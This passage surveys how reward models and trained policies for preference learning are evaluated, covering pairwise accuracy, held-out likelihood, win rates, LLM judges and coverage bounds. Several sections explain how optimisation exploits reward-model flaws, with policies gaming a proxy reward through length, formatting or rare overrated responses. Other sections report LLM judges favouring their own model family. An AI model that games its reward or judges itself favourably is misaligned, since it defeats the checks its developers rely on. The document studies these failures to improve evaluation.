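### Accuracy and regret in a controlled setting

Comparisons between released reward models mix many differences together. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) limited these differences by training ten reward models from the same starting point, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs.

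For each combination, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward. They divided the first policy's improvement in gold reward by the second's to get the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained with similarly accurate proxies could still differ considerably.

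#### When accuracy would be enough

Wen and colleagues also describe a situation in which accuracy would tell a developer everything. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus random noise, that both follow normal distributions, and that the noise is independent of the true reward. Let σ_r be the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ that of the noise. On average, the share of any increase in the learned reward that is real is

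$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

Wen and colleagues calculated the link between *d* and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact formula:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

At 75% ranking accuracy, half of any gain in the learned reward is a gain in the true reward. The share is about 90% at 90% accuracy and only a quarter at 67%. Optimising harder against such a reward raises the true reward by less than it raises the learned reward, but never lowers it.

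The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. With a gold model trained on unaltered labels, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-N selected from more responses. When the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels reversed, the gold reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies that had shown hardly any drop with the first gold model. The errors of a real reward model are often systematic. The policy can exploit a tendency to overrate long answers, for example, but accuracy doesn't distinguish that tendency from harmless random error.

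#### A weak test of probabilities

The same study comes closest to directly comparing accuracy with a probability-based measure, expected calibration error. With five responses per prompt, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.66 with best-of-N results and 0.67 with PPO results, compared with 0.17 and 0.06 for expected calibration error.

This is evidence against using calibration error to choose a reward model, but it is only weak evidence about likelihood, which also reflects how well a model distinguishes between pairs. Wen and colleagues also ran PPO without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. With no penalty, the ideal policy writes the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so the size of the margins matters much less than when a developer has to balance reward against the penalty.

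### Matching the test to the use

How well accuracy predicts a policy's performance also depends on the test pairs. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs matched a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. PPO changes the policy more, so more of the responses the reward model scores are near the top of the ranking.

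Accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of the PPO results as the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite more of the test prompts, even when the rewriting kept the meaning the same. Best-of-N was less sensitive to paraphrasing. For a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt was generally more useful than using more prompts, although the benefit shrank as the test set grew.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge what will satisfy a particular person, a use that general benchmarks neglect. Each of its 2,830 questions has one answer that meets the user's own criteria and one designed to avoid them. Human raters gave the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%.

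Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. A larger language model judged the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised test sets, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14.

A test designed for the intended use may well be better, but these results are too weak to show it. With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper argues that its rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs. That many pairs makes each accuracy precise, but it doesn't make up for having only six models to compare.

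### Equal accuracy, opposite results

The strongest evidence against relying on accuracy comes from *R-Align*, a study of generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before naming the better response. The researchers compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, with RRM-32B, a specialised judge. Their accuracies were nearly identical on three benchmarks:

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Preference Proxy Evaluations |
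|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, accuracy | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| RRM-32B, accuracy | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, right answer for a wrong reason | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B, right answer for a wrong reason | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

The researchers used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

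Differences in reward scale can't explain this, because both judges gave rewards of the same size. Each compared every new response with a fixed reference answer, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise.

The last two rows of the table suggest a reason. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked each correct verdict against a reference explanation of why the preferred response was better. RRM-32B much more often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by praising an answer's bullet points when its advantage was empathy. A policy trained by such a judge can learn to write bullet points even when they aren't what makes an answer better.

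Across seven judges, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the average performance of the trained policies. A stricter score, which counted a verdict only if the reasoning was also sound, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

These figures make accuracy look worse than it usually was. The seven judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between about 73% and 76%, and RRM-32B has a large effect on the correlation. Without RRM-32B, the correlations for accuracy, recalculated from the published scores, range from 0.65 to 0.81. On HelpSteer3, the stricter score then has a correlation of 0.90, against 0.81 for accuracy, but that difference means little with six judges. Accuracy was a reasonable guide to most of these judges but failed badly on RRM-32B, whose exploitable flaw made it the judge a developer would most need to identify.

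Held-out likelihood could easily have missed that flaw too. If well-formatted answers are usually better in the test data, a reward model that relies on formatting can choose the right response and predict the labels with suitable confidence. Accuracy and likelihood are both averages over a fixed set of pairs, so they weight each kind of response by how often it appears there. A mistake that affects one pair in a thousand can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it noticeably raises the held-out loss only if the reward model is very confident in the wrong answer. But during training, the policy can learn to always write responses that trigger the mistake.

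## The case for judging only what the trained policy writes

Users see only what the trained policy writes, which can differ greatly from the responses in the held-out pairs. Building on this difference, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions that an evaluation of a text-generating model should meet and prove that only a form of win rate meets both.

### The two conditions

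In preference data, the prompts come from a population, and each of the two responses comes from a source such as a language model. To evaluate a policy, Zhang and Ranganath replace one source with that policy and treat the other as its opponent.

Preference-consistency means that in any single comparison, a response's score must be higher the more likely raters are to prefer it to the opponent's response. Prevalence-consistency means that a policy's score must be the average of the scores for its responses, weighted by how often it writes each one. If a policy writes response A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, its score must be 90% of the score for always writing A plus 10% of the score for always writing B. The score must also be averaged this way over prompts and over the opponent's responses.

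The proof applies prevalence-consistency to the prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses in turn. This breaks the score into a sum over single comparisons, each weighted by its probability. By preference-consistency, the value of each comparison must then be an increasing function *h* of the probability that raters prefer the policy's response. The only scores left have the form

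$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\text{opponent}}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If *h* is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, it is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's. RLHF maximises this difference, apart from the penalty, so average true reward is also a form of win rate.

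Under the Bradley-Terry model, every strictly increasing *h* has the same ideal policy, which writes only the highest-reward responses. Once training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, different choices of *h* can lead to different policies. In one example from the paper, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the policy that maximises the ordinary win rate writes A about three-quarters of the time, compared with more than 98% for the policy that maximises the log-odds version.

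### What fixed pairs leave out

A score on fixed pairs fails prevalence-consistency because the dataset sets the weights. An appendix to *Preference learning made easy* describes a case where this goes badly wrong. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and A to C 99% of the time. The reference policy writes A and B equally often and almost never C. The held-out pairs all come from the reference policy, so they all compare A with B. The table shows two policies trained with beta set to 1.

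| | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | Held-out loss | Win rate over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.500 | 59% |
| Second policy | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.500 | 8% |

Both policies are four times as likely to write A as B, so they predict the raters' 80% preference exactly and reach the entropy floor. They also have the same pairwise accuracy and policy ranking accuracy. The second policy nearly always writes a response that raters dislike, but no held-out pair contains it.

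### When the loss and the win rate both fall

More suitable pairs would expose the second policy, but they would not fix a further problem with DPO. Zhang and Ranganath say an objective has win rate-correspondence if improving the objective always improves win rate. Objectives that are a form of win rate have this property automatically. DPO lacks it, even if each pair has one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy, and the true preference probabilities are known.

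They prove this by counterexample. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The starting policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, and beta is 1. Consider a training step that changes the policy as follows:

| | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | DPO loss | Win rate over starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 71% |
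| After the step | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% |

The step lowers the loss but makes the policy worse. Most of the drop in loss comes from comparisons of B with C. Before the step, the implicit rewards predict that 97% of raters prefer B, when the true figure is 60%. This overconfidence results in an average loss of 1.44 nats per comparison. After the step, they predict 15%, which wrongly implies that most raters prefer C, but the average loss is only 1.22 nats. The win rate falls because the policy now writes C, the worst response, a third of the time.

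In this example, the policy also moves slightly further from its starting point, from a divergence of 0.86 nats to 0.87, so the lower DPO loss doesn't have the benefit of keeping the policy closer to that point.

On held-out pairs drawn entirely from the starting policy, excluding pairs of identical responses, the loss would be 1.10 before the step and 0.95 after it. Both losses are worse than the 0.693 from guessing, although both policies beat the starting policy about 70% of the time. A developer who relied on the raw loss would reject both policies.

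The fall in win rate is small, and the example has only three possible responses. It proves that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, but not that the two measures often disagree. Zhang and Ranganath also plotted thousands of randomly chosen policies in settings like this one. They found pairs of policies on which the measures disagreed, even when the starting policy gave all three responses the same probability. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with real language models.

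### Optimisation matters more than the objective

If win rate is the right measure, training methods that maximise it directly should produce the best policies. DPO lacks win rate-correspondence, and training only on the preferred responses has a built-in limit. Zhang and Ranganath show that, even if such training works perfectly, the new policy's win rate over the starting policy is 50% plus twice the variance of the responses' average win rates. If raters always agree and the responses are evenly spread from worst to best, that win rate is about 67%, the same as for best-of-2 sampling.

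In the experiments, however, the methods that directly maximise win rate did worse than the theory suggests, because they were hard to optimise. How well a training run optimised its objective was a better predictor of the policy's performance than the choices that determine the objective's ideal solution.

This result weakens the practical case for training on win rate but strengthens the case for evaluating policies with it. If a policy's quality depends so much on how well the optimisation goes, a developer cannot predict it from the objective or the reward model. Zhang and Ranganath advise developers to choose among DPO checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) by win rate instead of loss. They also recommend either making methods such as DPO more like direct win rate maximisation or finding better ways to optimise win rate.

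The experiments show how imprecise win rates can be. The test set had 100 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The judge model was 68.8% accurate, although some of its errors may reflect disagreement among the human labelers.

Choosing the best of several checkpoints adds to the problem, because the highest measured win rate is partly due to luck. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent errors with a standard deviation of five points, the highest win rate would be almost eight points too high on average. A developer should therefore measure the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

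### The choice of opponent

The theorem does not specify which opponent to use, and the choice can change which policy looks better. Suppose one policy's responses always have a reward of 1, while another's have a reward of 4 half the time and −1 the other half. If the opponent's responses have a reward of 0, the first policy wins 73% of comparisons and the second wins 63%. If the opponent's responses have a reward of 4, the first wins 5% and the second wins 25%.

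The preferences in this example follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the reversal isn't due to inconsistent raters. The log-odds version of win rate puts the erratic policy ahead by 0.5 against any opponent, because its average reward is higher. Both versions satisfy Zhang and Ranganath's conditions but can disagree about which policy is better.

Language models used as judges add inconsistencies of their own. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) checked whether a judge's verdicts on three models' answers contradicted one another, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on about 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the three models, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on more than 20%. Averaging over all the instructions removed the cycles between models, but rankings by win rate still depended on which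 model the others were compared with. Comparing every pair of models raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 95.0% to 96.4%.

A larger test, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), found a bigger effect. It used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for the best opponent and 0.32 for the worst. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the group. It beat all the others on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models compared.

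The checkpoint a policy started from can become a poor baseline for a similar reason. If later checkpoints beat it on nearly every prompt, comparing them with it gives little information about which one is best. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing models directly when there are only two or three.

### The choice of judge

The same outputs can have very different win rates with different judges. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several methods and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2 with two versions of GPT-4 as judges. A DPO policy trained on its own latest responses had a length-adjusted win rate of 83.1% with the older judge and a little over 60% with GPT-4o. A policy trained on pairs collected in advance scored much lower with both judges, at 53.2% and just under 40%, so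 the ranking was more reliable than the win rates.

Some judges' biases favor the habits that preference training tends to encourage. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language-model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the 12 chose the longer response more often than people did. In nine of the 12 combinations where the judge and the writer came from the same model family, the judge favored the writer.

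This problem persists in newer models. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, hid the models' names from the judges, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still the only judge to rank itself first. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average score of 6.40, while the other judges gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29. The researchers could not tell whether a similar preference for another model from the same company came from recognizing its style or from a real disagreement about quality.

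More prompts do not correct a biased judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the relationship between the win rate a judge reports and the true human win rate θ:

$$\text{reported win rate}=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Here *q*₁ is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the policy's response, and *q*₀ is how often it agrees when they prefer the opponent's. Suppose the policy writes longer answers and the judge favors them, so *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 70%. If people prefer each side equally often, the measured win rate is 60%. If the judge instead agrees with people 80% of the time in both cases, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56%.

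Developers can correct the bias by having people label a random sample of the comparisons. They can then estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ and solve the equation for θ, or subtract the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that subtraction gives the more precise estimate in large samples. The accuracy of either correction depends on the number of new human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that published results usually have no confidence interval.

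### Cost and noise

Detecting a small difference between policies takes many prompts. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate the two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that a developer needs 617 separating prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that this model is better. When both models face a fixed opponent, they get the same verdict on many prompts, so the total needed rises to between 1,012 and 1,372, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard.

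Policies also write different answers each time. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared language models, including compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, first with independent random draws and then with the same draws for both models. Sharing the draws increased the number of ties by 11% to 24% in three of the comparisons and changed the ranking by average win rate. Some apparent differences in quality can therefore be due to chance.

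### Does the theorem apply to reward models?

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem is about models that write responses, which reward models don't do. To measure a reward model's win rate, a developer has to choose how to use it, such as best-of-16 or PPO with a particular beta, and test the resulting policy. The same reward model can do well in one use and badly in another, as the Llama-based ones in *RewardBench 2* did.

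A score can also fail Zhang and Ranganath's conditions and still be a useful predictor. The *RewardBench 2* score fails them but predicted best-of-16 results well. The theorem is about what should count as a good policy, while a developer choosing between reward models needs to predict how good the policy will be before it exists. The developer cannot use win rate at that stage because there are no outputs to judge.

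Prevalence-consistency is open to question. It requires a policy's score to be an average, so a dangerous response that the policy writes once in 10,000 times can lower its ordinary win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A developer may reasonably want a measure that gives such a response more weight than its frequency, or one that rewards variety, and neither would satisfy prevalence-consistency.

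Once training has begun, a cheaper option is to run a reward model on the policy's own responses. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints this way, using 470 held-out prompts and an open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, with an adjustment for length. This method weights responses by how often the policy writes them, as Zhang and Ranganath require, but it replaces people's preferences with a model's predictions of them. Athene had also supplied the rewards for training, so the highest-scoring checkpoint could have been the one that best exploited Athene's mistakes.

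## Whether held-out pairs resemble what the trained policy writes

The three views differ first on whether a fixed set of held-out pairs becomes outdated during training. Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, which can include ones that the reference policy almost never writes.

### Why optimisation finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model underrates some good responses and overrates some bad ones. Overrating does more harm, because the policy writes the overrated responses more often, whereas it can usually write other good responses in place of the underrated ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses therefore favors both good responses and overrated ones.

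*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the problem using the example of choosing among several options with unknown average payoffs. If an option appears only a few times in the data, its estimate is unreliable, so an option may have the highest estimate only by chance. Maximum likelihood fails for the same reason in the example that Zhu and colleagues constructed. Their data contain many comparisons between two responses but only one comparison with a third. The label on that one comparison has about a 27% chance of contradicting the true rewards, and more comparisons of the first two responses can't correct it.

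A held-out set may reveal little of this, as a numerical example shows. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses is a particular bad type. Ordinary responses all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model correctly scores them 0. The bad type has a true reward of −3, so about 95% of raters would prefer an ordinary response, but the reward model scores it 5.

About two in 10,000 held-out pairs from the reference policy contain the bad type. The reward model's loss on each of these pairs is about 4.6 nats higher than a perfect model's, which raises the average loss by about 0.001 nats and lowers accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. A test set of 11,535 pairs would contain two or three such pairs, and the standard error of its average loss would be about four times the increase in average loss.

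The table shows how often the bad type appears once a developer uses this reward model.

| Use of the reward model | Share of responses of the bad type |
|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.01% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.16% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% |
| Best policy with beta at 1 | 1.5% |
| Best policy with beta at 0.5 | 69% |
| Best policy with beta at 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

Best-of-10,000 picks a response of the bad type whenever at least one of the 10,000 samples is of that type, which has probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. More generally, best-of-N starts to expose an error once it affects about one response in N. A held-out set of *n* pairs contains about 2*n*/N examples of such an error, so *n* must be much larger than N for the set to give a useful warning.

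### Over-optimisation against a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues first measured this effect in detail in their gold-reward experiments. Their learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion. They described the gain in gold reward, *R*, as a function of *d*, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

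Each method has its own fitted values of *a* and *b*. Roughly, *a* measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *b* measures how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats of divergence), and its predictions held when they then tested it at N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. For reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same at every size, so a larger reward model helped mainly by delaying and softening the decline.

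Independent, normally distributed errors can't fully explain these curves, because such errors would shrink the gains from optimisation but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers in other experiments.

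#### Validation loss and the final gold score

Gao and colleagues also compared held-out loss with the result of optimisation. They trained reward models with many combinations of size and amount of data, then measured each one's loss on 10,000 held-out pairs and its gold score under best-of-1,000 sampling. They expected reward models with the same validation loss to be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and they describe their results as weak evidence for this.

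This supports held-out likelihood as a test of reward models, but under favorable conditions. The held-out pairs and the best-of-1,000 candidates all came from the same policy. An error affecting one response in 1,000 would appear in about 20 of the 10,000 held-out pairs, enough to visibly affect the loss. The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise and the entropy floor was zero. The comparison did not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, whose responses can move much further from the held-out pairs.

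### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one in their 2026 study. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and each response has a probability *p* of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest allowed divergence from the reference policy, then

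$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2*pM*. The highest of *n* normal draws is on average at most *s*√(2 log *n*) above the mean. This limit applies to any reward model trained on the comparisons, however good its held-out loss. Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

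The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. When *p* is 1, it is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. The theory suggests a divergence budget of around log(*pM*), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

To test the formula, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena data and had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 responses to each. They arranged the responses in 300 pairs per prompt and labelled each pair with the gold model. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward over all the values of N they tried.

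These peaks rose in line with √log *M*. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels and best-of-N, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Across all settings, it explained 97.0% to 99.2% with noiseless labels and 94.7% to 96.3% with noisy ones. The exact shape is less certain, because log *M* fitted the smallest model about equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

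The study doesn't test whether held-out loss predicts the peak. The researchers also chose the best N using the gold reward, which a developer relying on a learned reward model can't do. The same language model wrote all the training and test responses, and the researchers reweighted or selected from those responses instead of training a new policy. In practice, a developer might reach a lower peak or go past the peak without noticing.

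### Low average error without low regret

The bound on policy regret based on held-out loss contains a coverage coefficient because of this mismatch between the held-out pairs and the policy's responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a policy can do without good coverage. It measures coverage by the largest value of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), the factor by which the trained policy increases a response's probability relative to the reference policy. Global coverage means that a single constant limits this factor for every possible policy, so the reference policy must give at least a minimum probability to every response that any policy might write.

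Their Proposition 4.1 states that if global coverage fails, a DPO policy can be arbitrarily bad even when its implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. The proof uses three responses, and the reference policy writes only the first two. The implicit reward is too low by the same small amount, *e*, on both. The policy's probabilities for these two responses then add up to exp(−*e*/β) instead of one, and the rest goes to the third response. With *e* = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the policy writes the third response 39% of the time.

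The held-out loss doesn't change, because the error is the same for both responses and cancels in the margin. Both responses also become less probable, which is a case of likelihood displacement. The policy's penalised objective is minus infinity, because the policy often writes text to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty is usually finite in practice, but a probability of one in a trillion causes much the same problem.

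#### What a penalty on the policy's own responses changes

Reinforcement learning has a safeguard that DPO lacks, because it applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy has just written. DPO's loss uses the reference policy only on the responses in the dataset. If the reward model's scores always lie between −*B* and *B*, the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the reference policy. The best policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, which has no penalty. Its penalty, β times the divergence, can therefore be no larger than the greatest possible gain in reward, 2*B*, so the divergence is at most 2*B*/β.

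Song and colleagues use this limit to prove a guarantee that needs only local coverage, meaning coverage of policies within that distance of the reference policy. The guarantee bounds the regret by a constant times the coverage coefficient times the root mean square error of the rewards. DPO has a similar guarantee only under global coverage.

Local coverage can still be poor, as the example of the rare bad response shows. With beta at 0.5, the best policy has a KL divergence of only 5.7 nats from the reference policy, yet it makes the bad type of response almost 7,000 times more likely. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay modest while the probability of one response rises by a large factor. Song and colleagues note that the coefficient can grow exponentially with the divergence.

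They also tested a remedy for DPO that adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the model's divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49 nats. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. This suggests that the fixed pairs had failed to stop the policy from moving away from the reference policy in ways that hurt DPO's results.

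In their gold-reward experiments, Gao and colleagues found that adding the penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

#### A stronger penalty for rare responses

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related result for best-of-N. Let ε be the root mean square error of the rewards on the reference policy's responses, and let *C* be the average of π*/π_ref over the responses of a good target policy π*. If the true and learned rewards lie between 0 and *R*_max and N is large enough, then, ignoring constant factors,

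$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-10,000 makes the second term 25 times larger. Huang and colleagues show that the regret does grow this way in some cases. They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √*C* × ε.

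Their method comes within a constant factor of this limit by replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in the probability ratio. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reference probability by (reward − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the example, the policy would write the bad type about 0.1% of the time with β at 0.5 and 0.5% with β at 0.1, compared with 69% and over 99.9% under the KL penalty.

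This is a form of pessimism, since it limits how far the policy relies on high scores for responses the data barely cover. It would also make the policy less likely to give an equally rare response whose high score was correct. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. A developer still has to choose beta well, and the best value depends on the coverage and the reward error, which are both usually unknown.

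### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar responses

A reward model can in theory fail on unfamiliar responses, but it takes experiments to measure how much it does. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reward models, whose rewards are explicit, with DPO models, whose rewards are implicit. They trained both kinds from three language models on each of three preference datasets, then measured pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows three of the nine combinations and the average of all nine, calculated from the published scores. HH-RLHF contains human-labelled conversations with Claude.

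| Language model and training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 78.8% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-7B, HH-RLHF | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Average of nine | 76.6% | 76.7% | 66.3% | 63.5% |

On average, the two kinds of reward were equally accurate on the familiar data, but explicit rewards were more accurate on the other datasets in all nine combinations. In the first two rows, a developer choosing by accuracy on the usual held-out set would have picked the implicit reward, which was less accurate on the other datasets. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from differences in labellers' preferences rather than from unfamiliar text. But that affects both kinds of reward, so it doesn't easily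 explain the gap between them.

#### Dependence on particular words

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to how each kind of reward changes during training. An explicit reward is computed from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Raising the reward for one response also raises it for others with similar representations, even if they use different words. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so how training changes the reward for a new response depends heavily on which tokens that response shares with the training data.

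The effect is clearest when every response is a single token and training changes only the final layer, which has separate weights for each token. The log-ratio between the chosen and rejected tokens depends only on the weights for those two, so training never changes the weights for a token that appears in no training pair. The difference in reward between two such tokens stays at zero, so accuracy on those pairs stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if tokens with similar meanings have similar representations.

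Razin and colleagues tested the explanation with prompts that asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both had perfect accuracy on the original wordings. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit rewards stayed at 100%, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2%. Accuracy that far below 50% means training had raised the implicit rewards of the rejected paraphrases relative to those of the chosen ones.

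They then trained both kinds of reward from six language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using more realistic data:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
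| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards were much worse when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. The gap remained when the researchers left the reference policy out of the implicit reward, so the reference policy wasn't the cause.

The result for mathematics and code is hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Lin, Seto and colleagues. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's reasoning section, which also covers mathematics and code. The explicit reward was 83.0% accurate and the implicit reward was 71.7% accurate. The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects therefore seems to depend on the models, test sets or training settings. The weakness on new wording matters more for preference training, because a policy trained on familiar kinds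 of prompt will often give familiar kinds of answer in different words.

#### Recognising good answers without writing them

Razin and colleagues also tested a task in which correct answers are much easier to recognise than to write. The prompt described a network of points, and a correct response listed a route that visited every point once and returned to the start. After training on correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter model scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of held-out pairs, and the explicit reward did so in 98.0%. Yet the language model behind the implicit reward wrote no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

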